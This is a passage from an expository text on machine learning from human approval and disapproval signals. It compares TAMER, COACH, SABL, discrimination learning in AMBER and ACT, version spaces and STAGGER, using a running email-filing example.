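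Feedback also has little effect under the standard rule when the learner already gives an action a high probability. When Receipts had a probability of 0.70, one "bad" lowered it by 0.11. If Receipts starts at 0.98, one "bad" lowers its preference by only 0.02, and its probability stays at about 0.98. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported an extreme case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, when they used COACH in the video game Minecraft. The learner sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. They suspected the cause was the direct link from a large visual input to a handful of actions, but the small updates described above would make any such lock harder to break.

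Arumugam and colleagues' version of COACH, Deep COACH, replaced the simple weighted sum with a neural network and added a term that keeps the action probabilities close to equal. The learner always takes the most likely action, so when the probabilities are close, a few signals of approval or disapproval are enough to change what it does. This also matters for the trainer, because the researchers expect people to give up if their feedback has no visible effect.

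### When praise weakens a rule

With TAMER, a "good" can make an action less likely, which should never happen. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up into one large signal. Then they taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

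The error term explains this. Suppose the early burst of rewards had raised the estimate for staying to 4, and the estimate for driving forward was 3.5. A single reward of +1 is 3 less than TAMER predicted. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate for staying drops to 3.4, below the estimate for driving forward. In COACH, the same +1 would have strengthened staying, because only the sign of the signal determines the direction of the change.

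This failure requires signals of different sizes. If TAMER keeps a separate estimate for each action, starts them all at zero, and receives at most one press of +1 or −1 per action, no estimate can rise above 1, so a "good" can never lower one. The filing assistant's two buttons would therefore avoid this failure, but a slider or a button that counts repeated presses could allow it.

Knox and Stone anticipated part of the problem. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they chose a learning rule that could follow a changing target. But the rule also follows the target down when the trainer is still pleased but less enthusiastic.

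The demonstration was part of a larger comparison in which one of the researchers trained the TurtleBot with a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check it:

- following the ball;
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near;
- backing away from a near ball and turning away from a distant one;
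- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- driving to the cylinder, after the trainer had used the ball as a lure to lead it there.

TAMER learned the first three tasks but tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them. The back-and-forth task also failed because of forgetting. After learning about the cylinder, the robot had lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. The lure task failed because TAMER cannot apply a reward given at the end to the long approach that led to it.

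Results from one trainer, who had helped design COACH, are weak evidence that it is generally better. MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulated grid, with 99 runs for each combination of method and trainer. When the simulated trainer's signals equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs never improved in 100 attempts. When the trainer praised every correct step, even those the learner already knew well, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The 29% isn't a fair measure of Knox and Stone's method, because the simulated TAMER added a fraction of each signal to a running total and left out the error term. This meant it could not unlearn in the way the robot did, so its failures must have had another cause.

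The choice between the methods thus depends on how people's praise changes over time. Praise declined only slowly in Ho and colleagues' dog-training experiments, so real operators seem to fall somewhere between the two simulated trainers.

Arumugam and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks in Minecraft, with two of the researchers as trainers. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER, a neural version of TAMER, both learned to walk to a gold block within a few attempts. Deep COACH needed fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes. Deep COACH also learned the second task, patrolling the edge of a room clockwise, with occasional lapses that it corrected. Deep TAMER kept stopping and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. On the gold-block task, most of the signals to Deep COACH were disapprovals, given mainly at the start. The novices in the kitchen study had favoured praise,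 so these experts may have been teaching in an unusual way.

### What silence means

None of the three methods changes anything when the operator stays silent. Knox and Stone's reason is that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left because the learner was good enough. In policy shaping, silence leaves D unchanged. In COACH, a signal of zero leaves the preferences unchanged, but it also means that the action was about as good as usual.

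Silence can be more informative when the operator has regular habits. If a dog trainer gives treats for correct behaviour and never punishes, withholding a treat means the behaviour was wrong, whereas silence from someone who only complains means it was right. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), a method that takes these habits into account when interpreting silence.

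SABL assumes that the operator first decides whether the action was correct and makes a mistake with probability ε. The operator then stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seemed correct, and with probability μ− after one that seemed wrong. This gives the chance of silence in each case:

- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after a wrong action: εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

An operator who mostly praises might have ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, and would stay silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones. If the learner tried one of four options that were equally likely to be right, silence would lower the chance that it had chosen correctly from 0.25 to about 0.07. For an operator who mostly complains, the two μ values are swapped, and silence raises the chance to about 0.60. If the operator is equally likely to comment on correct and wrong actions, the chance stays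 at 0.25. So a learner that mistakes a praiser for a complainer will become more confident in a wrong action each time the operator says nothing about it.

The researchers tested SABL on people who taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. In 125 of the 227 training sessions in two such studies, volunteers mostly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones. They usually responded to both kinds of action in 93 sessions, mostly just punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3. But these volunteers included members of dog-training forums. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues report very different habits among paid workers on Mechanical Turk. In three studies with various animated learners, the workers regularly responded to both kinds of action in 446 of 519 sessions. A designer therefore can't assume that silence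 means the same thing from every trainer.

A second method, I-SABL, works out the operator's habits during training. Once explicit verdicts have shown which action is right in some situations, it can check whether the operator was silent more often after right or wrong actions there. It then picks, for each situation, the action with the highest score on

α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × (silences),

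where α is a positive weight and β can be positive or negative, depending on what silence appears to mean for this person.

The first study compared SABL with two methods that treated feedback as a numerical reward and averaged it. One ignored silence, as TAMER does. The other, like Cobot, counted silence as a reward of zero, so the estimate for an action gradually returned to zero when nobody commented on it. SABL learned the correct response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the other two. The researchers had set μ+ and μ− to the same value, which made SABL ignore silence too, so its success did not depend on interpreting silence. The result supports treating verdicts as evidence about which action is right, as policy shaping also does.

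The second study directly tested whether interpreting a trainer's silence helps learning. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL also learned more slowly than in the first study, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of dog trainers, who tended to leave mistakes unpunished. Only 26 people completed training, but the size of the gap is consistent with that explanation.

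I-SABL would have more trouble with an operator whose habits change. An operator might praise every correct filing for a week, then lose interest and stop. Until the learner updates its estimate of that person's habits, it will treat their silence after a correct filing as disapproval.

### Live teaching in newer robots

Later systems combine these ideas with larger neural networks, and several try to reduce the operator's work. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023), Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues trained a robot arm with a TAMER-like predictor, but let the operator judge each move before it happened. The arm had a few ready-made skills, such as picking up or pushing an object. A screen showed which skill the arm proposed to use and where. The arm acted only if the operator answered "good", and otherwise had to propose another move.

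Early in training, nearly all proposals were bad, so Hiranaka and colleagues had the network learn from equal numbers of approved and rejected ones. The tasks included sweeping a toy into a dustpan with a broom and putting a toy away in a drawer. They report that the arm learned more safely and from fewer attempts than with standard reinforcement learning, and with much less human effort than methods in which a person judges every small movement. One person trained the arm twice on each real-world task.

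*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the button with a decoder that turns a person's brain signals into rewards for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up and place objects without hitting obstacles. It did significantly better than an arm that received only sparse rewards, and about as well as one with a hand-written reward for progress. This system has no missing button presses to interpret, but the decoder can make mistakes. In policy shaping, C would have to account for those mistakes as well as the operator's.

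The difficulty with ordinary buttons is the number of presses they require. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as quick and easy to give, but says a robot needs more of them because each conveys so little. As one remedy, it considers having the robot ask for a rating at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the person to offer one. This would also make silence easier to interpret, since a person who ignores a question is probably no longer attentive. However, it would interrupt people more often, and earlier research found that they tire of constant questions.

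*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with changes in a person's standards. It builds on GUIDE, a system that uses a person's moment-to-moment ratings directly as rewards and also trains a model to predict them, so that learning can continue after the person leaves. Pref-GUIDE converts the ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time. A lukewarm rating then counts as approval if the person rated everything else around that time lower, regardless of how they rated things an hour earlier. This should help with the TurtleBot's kind of unlearning, because the learner would no longer compare a single late reward with the burst of rewards at the start.

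Other researchers want to do without the live operator. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that human supervision limits how long and how widely a robot can train, because people get tired, react late and cost money. They are describing people who take over the controls when a robot gets into trouble, but people who watch and press "good" or "bad" have the same limits. Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, aims to correct the robot without a person present. GUIDE's predictor similarly replaces the operator's ratings, but it can only apply the standards the operator had before leaving.

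## Adding a condition after disapproval

A rule has the same strength in every situation it covers. If the rule is right in some of those situations and wrong in others, no single strength is correct for all of them.

A program learning English might put "a" before the name of every object it describes. Its operator approves of "the dog chases a ball" and disapproves of "the dog chases a balls". If the program keeps a single estimate of the verdict for this rule, as TAMER would, approvals pull the estimate towards +1 and disapprovals towards −1. When half the objects are plural, the estimate stays near 0. The program is then wrong half the time whether it says "a" before everything or nothing, and further feedback doesn't help. When nine objects in ten are singular, the estimate settles near 0.8 and the program keeps saying "a balls" indefinitely.

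Narrowing the rule to singular objects would solve this, but the operator says only "bad", so the learner has to find that condition itself.

### Comparing a success with a failure

Several early programs found the condition by comparing an occasion when the rule worked with one when it failed. Bundy and colleagues call this *discrimination* and describe a procedure that comes down to three steps:

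1. Keep a record of a situation in which the rule worked and one in which it failed.
2. Go through a fixed list of features and find one that was true in the first situation and false in the second.
3. Add that feature to the "if" part of the rule.

The "a balls" mistake is an example from the paper. The program's rule is "if you want to describe X, and X is the object of event Y, put 'a' before X", where X and Y are *variables* that can stand for any thing and any event. The rule worked when X was "ball" and Y was event 1, but failed when X was "balls" and Y was event 2. Two of the four features in the list concern whether X is *definite*, meaning that the listener already knows which one the speaker means.

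| Feature | "ball", event 1 (worked) | "balls", event 2 (failed) |
|---|---|---|
| X is singular | true | false |
| X is not singular | false | true |
| X is definite | false | false |
| X is not definite | true | true |

Only "X is singular" was true when the rule worked and false when it failed, so the rule becomes "if you want to describe X, and X is the object of event Y, and X is singular, put 'a' before X". It still applies to "ball" but no longer to "balls".

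The new rule is still too broad. If the dog chases a ball that the listener already knows about, the program will produce "a ball" instead of "the ball". If the operator disapproves, the program can repeat the comparison. Both balls are singular, but only the first was "not definite", so that becomes the next condition. The finished rule in Bundy and colleagues' paper has both conditions. Each round fixes one fault, so a rule that needs several conditions usually needs several disapprovals.

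Discrimination only limits when the program says "a". It doesn't teach the program to say "some balls", which has to come from another rule.

The operator may need to give only one "good" and one "bad", but the learner has to remember the circumstances of past successes. A learner that stores only a running total, such as approvals minus disapprovals, can't make the comparison, because the total doesn't include what was true on each occasion.

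### When several features differ

Suppose the list also includes "event Y is in the past", and that event 1 was in the past but event 2 was not. Now two features separate the success from the failure, and the program can't determine whether "a" depends on number or on tense. Bundy and colleagues call this a *far miss*. A *near miss* is a failure that differs from the success in only one relevant feature. They take the idea from Patrick Winston's program, which learned concepts such as "arch" from examples and near misses.

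Far misses are probably the norm outside constructed examples. Suppose a learner's list contains ten irrelevant features, each as likely to be true as false on any occasion. Two occasions will differ on five of them on average, and will agree on all ten only once in 1,024 comparisons. If the list also includes the opposite of each feature, as the one above does, every difference produces a candidate condition.

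The programs that Bundy and colleagues compared handled far misses in different ways. In Donald Waterman's poker program, the trainer supplied the correct decision along with "relevance information", which named the features that mattered. For "a balls", a trainer would say that number matters and tense doesn't. This settles the question at once, but the trainer has to know which features the program uses, and an operator with two buttons can't name one.

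Pat Langley's program AMBER made a separate rule for each candidate:

- if X is the object of event Y and X is singular, put "a" before X;
- if X is the object of event Y and Y is in the past, put "a" before X.

It then relied on later feedback to rank them. The rule about the past would sometimes produce "a balls" again, and would lose priority each time it did.

Pavel Brazdil's program ELM, which learned procedures for arithmetic and algebra, keeps a single rule and joins the candidate conditions with "or": "if X is the object of event Y, and X is singular or Y is in the past, put 'a' before X". When this rule fails on "balls" in a past event, ELM compares the failure with the original success. Both events are in the past, so that feature can't explain the difference, and ELM removes it and keeps "singular".

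Langley's two rules and Brazdil's single rule cover the same situations, so both programs could make the same next mistake, but they respond differently to another "bad". Brazdil's ELM deletes a candidate after one counterexample, which is fast but risky with a human operator. If the operator mistakenly disapproves of "a ball" in a present event, ELM drops "singular" and keeps "past". In Langley's AMBER, the same mistake only lowers the correct rule's priority, which later successes can restore. Langley told Bundy and colleagues that this gradual method helped AMBER learn from unreliable data. People's verdicts are often inconsistent, so AMBER's method seems safer for live training, even though it needs more feedback.

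An operator who controls the examples can avoid far misses. Winston's program depended on a teacher to present examples in a suitable order. In the "a" example, the operator could show the program one ball and then several balls in otherwise identical scenes. An operator who only watches the learner at work cannot choose the situations it encounters.

### How AMBER sorted its candidates

*A Model of Early Syntactic Development* (Langley, 1982) describes AMBER, a model of how young children learn to talk. AMBER received a description of an event, predicted a sentence, and compared its prediction with the sentence an adult would say. Langley tested the one-rule-per-candidate approach on randomly generated sentences, so a success and a failure usually differed in several ways.

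One of AMBER's early rules put "is" before every action. When AMBER predicted "Daddy is bouncing the ball" and the adult said "Daddy was bouncing the ball", AMBER compared this event with an earlier one in which "is" had been correct. The earlier action was in the present, so AMBER made a new version of the rule with that condition. The new version later failed on "The boys are bouncing the ball". This time the difference was in the agent, so AMBER added two linked conditions requiring that the action have an agent and that the agent be singular.

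Each new version started with a low strength and gained some whenever a later comparison produced it again. A condition that matters turns up in more comparisons than an accidental one, so the correct versions gradually became stronger than the others. The original rule lost strength with every error.

AMBER mastered the ending "-ing" after 63 sample sentences, articles such as "a" and "the" after 166, and auxiliary verbs such as "is" after 306. Langley says "is" took longer than "-ing" because it needs three sets of conditions rather than one. Children learn these parts of English in nearly the same order, with two pairs swapped. An operator with two buttons would probably have to judge more sentences than AMBER needed, because AMBER saw the correct sentence every time.

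Learners that use numerical weights can make a similar comparison without creating new rules. Suppose a TAMER-like learner predicts the verdict on "a" by adding two weights, one that always counts and one that counts only for singular objects. Both start at 0, and the step size is 0.2. A "good" for "a ball" raises both weights to 0.2. A "bad" for "a balls" gives an error of −1.2 and lowers only the weight that always counts, to −0.04. The learner now predicts 0.16 for "a ball" and −0.04 for "a balls", so it has begun to tell them apart after two presses. If there were a third weight for past events, the first "good" would raise it as much as the weight for singular objects, and the learner would need more feedback to separate the two.

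### Replacing a variable with a value

A learner can also narrow a rule by replacing one of its variables with a specific value. In the email example, "if the sender is any shop, file under Receipts" could become "if the sender is the bookshop, file under Receipts". Bundy and colleagues treat this as a special case of adding a condition, since it has the same effect as adding "and the shop is the bookshop". Replacing the variable can make the rule more efficient, because the program checks the value while matching the rule to the situation.

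The replacement can also be a pattern. In the arithmetic example, a rule for any sum X1 + X2 worked when X1 was 3 + 1 but failed when X1 was 3. The program replaces X1 with "a sum of two numbers", so the rule then applies only to sums whose first part is itself a sum.

*A General Learning Theory and its application to Schema Abstraction* (Anderson, Kline and Beasley, 1978) describes this kind of replacement in ACT, a computer simulation of human learning. In one example, ACT had to sort pictures into two categories. It learned that a picture of two large red triangles and a picture of two large blue circles both belonged to category A, and concluded that any picture of two large shapes did. But a later picture, of two large blue triangles, belonged to category B.

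The failure differed from the red triangles only in colour, so ACT made the rule "two large red shapes of any kind are in category A". It differed from the blue circles only in shape, so ACT made a second rule, "two large circles of any colour are in category A". Both rules are correct, because the category consisted of pictures that were red, circular or both. A single rule with one added condition would have missed some of these pictures.

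### Keeping the old rule

ACT keeps the original rule when it makes a narrower version. Anderson and colleagues give the example "if a place has a warm climate and ample rainfall, it can grow rice", which is too general because the land also has to be flat. ACT can make a second rule that also requires flat land. When both rules match and are strong enough for ACT to consider them, it applies the more specific one.

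On a warm, wet mountainside, however, only the old rule matches, and it gives the same wrong answer as before. Adding a condition therefore stops the mistake only if the old rule also becomes weaker. Weakening it was a poor repair while it was the only rule that handled flat land correctly, but it does little harm once the narrower rule can handle those cases.

ACT gives a new rule a strength of 0.1. It adds 0.05 whenever it creates the same rule again and 0.025 whenever the rule applies. Negative feedback cuts a rule's strength by a quarter. For a rule with a strength of 1, this cancels the gains from at least ten uses.

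Whenever the narrow rule applies, ACT also adds 0.025 to the strength of more general rules with the same action. The old rice rule therefore gains strength from the successes of its replacement, and it weakens only if its own mistakes are frequent enough to outweigh these gains.

A rule that is still too broad can be harmless if a narrower rule always applies first. *Complex Learning Processes* (1978), by the same three researchers, describes such a case. ACT was learning which endings to use for singular and plural subjects in the present and past tense. It eventually produced correct sentences even though two of its four rules still lacked a condition. One of these used the singular present form for any singular subject, whatever the tense. When the event was in the past, a more specific rule usually applied instead and prevented the error. This also kept ACT from finding the missing condition,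 because it could discriminate only after a mistake.

### What ACT does with a verdict

In ACT, either a human observer or another of the program's own rules can mark an action as wrong. ACT treats every other action as correct. This is convenient for an operator who comments only on mistakes, but risky if the operator stops watching. An unnoticed mistake can then serve as the "success" in a later comparison and lead ACT to add the wrong condition.

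The tense example from *Complex Learning Processes* shows how ACT searches for a condition. Suppose ACT produces "The boy hits the girl" for a present event, which is right, and for a past event, which is wrong. It first detects that the two events happened at different times. Then it retrieves its stored information about the time of the more recent event and checks whether the same was true of the earlier one.

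The condition ACT adds depends on whether the success or the failure came last. If the success came last, ACT finds that its time was the present and adds the condition "the time is present". If the failure came last, ACT finds that its time was the past and adds "the time is not past". A future event meets the second condition but not the first, so the same two verdicts given in a different order can produce different rules.

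If ACT finds no feature that separates the success from the failure, it makes no new rule. Anderson and colleagues' reason is that the feedback may have been unreliable.

A "bad" can help a program avoid making useless rules, as two versions of ACT show. After every use of a rule, the earlier version added a randomly chosen fact about the situation as a condition, whether or not the action had been correct. It could find the right condition this way, but only after making a very large number of useless rules. The later version searches for a condition only when it has both a success and a failure to compare, and it favours facts that are closely connected to the current situation or have been useful before.

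### Who noticed the failure and who named the condition

In most of these programs, the blame came from something other than a person pressing "bad". AMBER compared its sentences with an adult's. Brazdil's ELM had a separate component that already had the correct rules and could produce the right sequence of steps for comparison. Bundy and colleagues dismiss this component as "ad hoc scaffolding", but point out that ELM would learn in the same way if a user supplied the correct steps. *Learning to Search* (Langley, 1985) describes a later program, SAGE, which also used discrimination and had five methods of its own for assigning credit and blame.

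In *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, Waterman (1968) separately tested versions of the poker program with manual training, automatic training and no explicit training. In the automatic version, an expert program replaced the trainer. The version without explicit training worked from logical statements about poker. Waterman concludes that the program needed few rules and few training trials to bet well, but this doesn't mean a person's simple approval and disapproval would have been enough.

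In *Action Rule Induction from Cause-Effect Pairs Learned through Robot-Teacher Interaction* (2008), Agostini, Celaya and colleagues had a robot arm move boxes around a grid of nine cells. It had to bring a marked box to a goal cell without pushing any box off the grid. The robot began without knowing what its actions would do. When it couldn't solve a task, the teacher told it which actions to perform, and the robot turned those actions into rules.

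For each action, the robot recorded which cells had changed. The contents of those cells before the action became the rule's conditions, and their contents afterwards became the expected outcome. This leaves out any cell whose contents matter but don't change. In one lesson, the robot pushed two boxes along a row, from cells 8 and 7. Cell 7 held a box both before and after the push, because one box took the other's place, so the robot's rule included no condition for cell 7.

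Later the robot used the rule when cell 7 was empty, and the boxes did not end up where the rule predicted. The robot detected this without any disapproval from the teacher. The teacher then explained that cell 7 had to contain a box. The robot added this condition to the action and updated every rule that included the action, so one explanation corrected several rules. When the robot faced the same problem again, none of its rules could solve it directly, so it combined the corrected rule with an older one into a plan. The plan worked, though it wasn't the shortest solution.

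This is the reverse of training with two buttons, where the operator notices the failure and the learner has to find the condition.

| Learner | Source of the blame | Who or what chooses the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Waterman's poker program | A person or a program, depending on the version | The trainer, through relevance information |
| AMBER | Comparison with an adult's sentence | The program, by sorting rival rules |
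| ELM | Comparison with steps from built-in correct rules | The program, by removing candidates |
| ACT | A human observer or ACT's own rules | The program |
| Robot arm | Comparison with the expected outcome | A human teacher |

ACT comes closest to learning from an operator's button presses. The others learned from a source of blame that was usually accurate and often supplied the right answer as well. Their results are good evidence that discrimination can find the right condition, but weaker evidence of how well it works when a person answers late, misses mistakes or changes standards.

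The robot's teacher could also have trouble explaining a failure. Agostini and colleagues accept that the teacher may name only some of the missing conditions at first and add others after later failures. They also allow for failures in which the rule was right but the robot misread its sensors. The teacher then has to use the explanation to correct how the robot interprets what it sees.

### Features the learner doesn't have

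All these methods can add only conditions that the learner can express. Suppose the language learner's list of features doesn't include "singular". If the remaining features are the same for "ball" and "balls", the learner has no condition to add. If the list includes "past" and the two events differ in tense, the learner will add "past". The new rule fits both examples, so the learner has no sign that anything is wrong. But it will say "a balls" about past events and leave out "a" when it describes a single ball in the present.

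In all the programs that Bundy and colleagues studied, people supplied the list of features. The researchers found it "difficult to see how it could be otherwise" and knew of no technique for inventing a missing feature. In 1985 they described automatically creating or revising such lists as the most urgent open problem in the field. Every irrelevant feature can produce more far misses and increase the number of examples the learner needs, so making the list as long as possible isn't a good solution.

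A human teacher can't get around this limit just by knowing the answer. The robot described the world only by the contents of nine cells. Agostini and colleagues mention that an object's density and a surface's friction may affect an action without changing during it. If a box didn't move because it was too heavy, the teacher would know why but couldn't express the reason in terms of the nine cells.

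A missing feature can also look like a mistake by the operator. The learner sees two situations that look identical to it, one marked "good" and the other "bad". The operator may have pressed the wrong button, the learner may have chosen the wrong condition after an earlier far miss, or the situations may differ in a way the learner can't represent. Bundy and colleagues point out that each cause needs a different repair. The learner should ignore a mistaken verdict, undo a wrong choice, and get a new feature if one is missing, but it often can't tell which repair is needed.

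In the virtual-dog experiment, the missing feature would be the dog's earlier behaviour. A learner that records only the dog's position and next move would receive both praise and scolding for the same move from the same position. If it also records the time of day, and the praise happened to come in the morning and the scolding in the afternoon, discrimination would add the condition "it is morning" to the rule.

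## Keeping a corrected rule from becoming too narrow

A learner that adds a condition after every "bad" can end up with a rule that covers little more than its first success. Suppose the filing assistant starts with "if the sender is a shop, file under Receipts". The success it remembers is a bookshop's order confirmation, which had an order number and an attachment and arrived on a weekday. The owner then disapproves of three filings:

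- A sale flyer arrived on a Saturday with no order number or attachment. The assistant has three differences to choose from and adds "arrived on a weekday".
- A weekday newsletter had neither an order number nor an attachment. The assistant adds "has an attachment".
- A weekday brochure came as an attachment. Only the order number is left, so the assistant adds "has an order number".

The rule now has four conditions, and two of them are irrelevant. An order confirmation that arrives on a Sunday will stay in the inbox. The assistant shows a notice only when it moves a message, so the owner has no button to press when it wrongly leaves one in the inbox. More disapproval can only narrow the rule further, and approval of the messages it still catches gives no evidence about the ones it misses.

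Bundy and colleagues warn that a program can over-constrain a rule in this way whenever it guesses among several differences. It should then delete the rule and try another difference, but it can do so only after it detects that it missed something.

The problem could have been prevented if the owner had approved of a Sunday order confirmation before the flyer arrived, because the assistant could then have concluded that the day didn't matter. A program that compares one success with one failure can easily miss such an earlier approval. Langley's SAGE uses only the rule's latest success. Langley accepts that this may lose information, because comparing every success with every failure would be impractical.

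### Closing in from both sides

In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented a method that uses every approval and disapproval without storing them. The *version space* is the set of all rules that agree with the signals so far. The learner only needs to keep the most specific and most general of these rules, because they define the boundaries of the set. Approval widens the specific boundary, and disapproval narrows the general one. When the boundaries meet, only one rule is left.

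Suppose the assistant considers three yes-or-no features: whether the sender is a shop, whether the message has an order number, and whether it has an attachment. A rule can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. Adding the rule "File nothing under Receipts" brings the total to 28. The owner wants order confirmations from shops filed under Receipts, with or without an attachment.

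| Message filed under Receipts | Signal | Most specific rule | Most general rule | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | nothing | everything | 28 |
| Shop, order number, attachment | good | shop, order number and attachment | everything | 8 |
| Shop, order number, no attachment | good | shop and order number | everything | 4 |
| Shop, no order number, attachment | bad | shop and order number | order number | 2 |
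| Not a shop, order number, attachment | bad | shop and order number | shop and order number | 1 |

The second approval shows that an attachment isn't necessary, so the specific rule drops that condition. The first "bad" requires a condition that both approved messages meet but the rejected one doesn't, and only the order number qualifies. The last "bad" adds "shop" for the same reason.

Approvals also prevent bad guesses. If the second signal had been a "bad" for a shop's message with neither an order number nor an attachment, the general boundary would have held two rules, "order number" and "attachment". Approving an order confirmation without an attachment would then have eliminated the "attachment" rule. Bundy and colleagues therefore recommend processing approvals before disapprovals where possible.

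The assistant in the table acts on the most general rule, so it starts by filing everything under Receipts. If it acted on the most specific rule, it would file nothing at first and never get a signal. Langley makes a similar argument about programs that learn to solve puzzles. A cautious learner does well when a helpful tutor supplies the examples, but a learner that must generate its own behaviour can't learn from moves it never makes. He adds that wrong moves do little harm in a puzzle, since they only lengthen the search. A wrong move by the assistant does more harm when it hides a letter from its owner.

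A compromise is to act when all the remaining rules give the same answer and ask the owner when they don't. After the third signal, the two rules left in the table differ only on messages that have an order number but don't come from a shop, so the assistant needs to ask about just one of those. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a similar example with four features. After five articles that a user has read or skipped, two rules remain, and they make different predictions only for crime stories that are also local.

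The same textbook explains that the method can classify new cases because it considers only rules that join conditions with "and". If it allowed every possible rule, the specific boundary would cover exactly the approved cases, and the general boundary would cover everything except the disapproved ones. The learner then couldn't classify any case it hadn't seen. Without some limit on the allowed rules, or a preference among them, a corrected rule would just be a list of past verdicts.

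### What one wrong press can do

Suppose the owner judges the same four messages but mistakenly presses "bad" for the second, the order confirmation without an attachment. The general boundary must exclude that message while still covering the first, so it becomes "attachment". The correct rule, "shop and order number", is no longer in the version space, and no later signal can restore it.

The next two disapprovals change the general boundary to "order number and attachment" and then to "shop, order number and attachment". The last rule is also the most specific one, so the boundaries meet and learning appears complete. Nothing looks inconsistent, but the rule misses every order confirmation without an attachment. If the owner later drags one into Receipts, no rule fits all the signals and the version space is empty.

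According to the textbook, a single misclassified example can throw off the whole system. *Generalizing Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1994) made the method more flexible. Each piece of evidence contributes its own set of possible rules, and the method keeps only the rules that all the sets share. These sets can come from any source, as long as two boundaries can represent them, so an operator's verdict need not exclude every rule that disagrees with it. Hirsh describes handling inconsistent data as one use.

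The version space can become empty even if the owner made no mistake. The owner may want Receipts to hold two kinds of message, such as shop orders without attachments and invoices that have no order number and come as attachments from people who aren't shops. These have none of the three features in common, so approving one of each widens the specific rule to "everything", which the next "bad" contradicts.

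Mitchell and colleagues' program LEX, which learned when to apply methods for solving integrals, handled some of these cases by starting a second rule when an approved case fell outside the first. Bundy and colleagues found that this works only if the examples arrive in a favourable order. If both kinds of approved case arrive before the first rejected one, the program widens a single rule to cover both and can't then separate them. They conclude that a learner needs to keep all its examples to learn such rules reliably. It must either wait until it has them all or be ready to start again when they seem to conflict.

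### Letting narrow and broad rules compete

Langley's programs avoid both problems because they keep the original rule alongside its narrower copies and use strength to choose between them, so the same wrong press does much less damage. For example, if the correct rule, "shop and order number", has a strength of 1 in ACT, the mistaken "bad" reduces it to 0.75 and creates a copy with the extra condition "attachment" at a strength of 0.1. In Anderson and colleagues' design, the chance that ACT considers a rule depends on its share of the total strength of the rules that might be relevant, so the correct rule becomes less likely to apply but remains available. It still matches order confirmations without attachments, and ten more uses restore its strength. The copy does no harm because it chooses the same folder.

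Competing rules can also cover several separate cases. Langley points out that discrimination compares one occasion with another and doesn't look for a feature common to all the successes. One rule can therefore specialize in shop orders and another in invoices. *A general theory of discrimination learning* lists further advantages: finding regularities in data with errors, recovering when the environment changes, and learning useful rules even when the program can't represent everything that matters.

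Bundy and colleagues were at first unconvinced by the idea of lowering a false rule's priority instead of correcting it. They call this a "strange technique" and find Langley's psychological justification for it dubious. But they report his reply that it lets AMBER learn rules with several cases, as well as cope with unreliable data.

Their more serious objection is that the outcome depends on which examples happen to be common. Suppose a program should use an article ("a" or "the") for anything that is singular or definite. After comparing a success with a failure, it creates three rules, which use an article for singular things, for definite things and for grammatical objects. The last rule is wrong, but a long run of phrases like "the balls", which are plural, definite and objects, strengthens it without strengthening the correct rule about singular things. Bundy and colleagues suggest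 storing the examples and ranking each rule by the proportion of them it explains.

They also note that discrimination alone can't detect conflicting signals or show that learning is finished, whereas there is at least a marked end when the boundaries meet. But in the example with the wrong press, that end came too early, which is another reason to prefer a ranking that later feedback can reverse.

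### Mistakes and changes of mind

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, tested a program called STAGGER on both wrong labels and changing targets. STAGGER starts with single features, such as "red" or "small", and gives each one two weights. One weight says how much the feature's presence raises or lowers the odds of a positive case, and the other does the same for its absence:

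- weight if present = share of positive cases with the feature ÷ share of negative cases with it
- weight if absent = share of positive cases without the feature ÷ share of negative cases without it

To judge a new case, STAGGER multiplies the overall odds by the relevant weight for each feature. Suppose the filing assistant used this method, and 18 of 20 approved filings had an order number, compared with 5 of 20 disapproved ones. An order number would multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, and its absence would multiply them by 0.1 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.13. If the owner then mistakenly disapproved a filing with an order number, the weights would change only to 3.15 and 0.14, whereas in a version space the same mistake could have eliminated the correct rule.

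Weights on single features can't express every rule, so STAGGER also combines features. When it wrongly predicts a positive case, it tries joining two useful features with "and", which narrows the rule. When it misses a positive case, it tries "or", which widens the rule. It can also try the opposite of a feature that predicts badly. A new combination replaces its parts only if it predicts better than they did. STAGGER keeps the parts and restores them if the combination later gets worse. An "and" combination usually gets worse by missing positive cases, so restoring its parts directly corrects a rule that has become too narrow.

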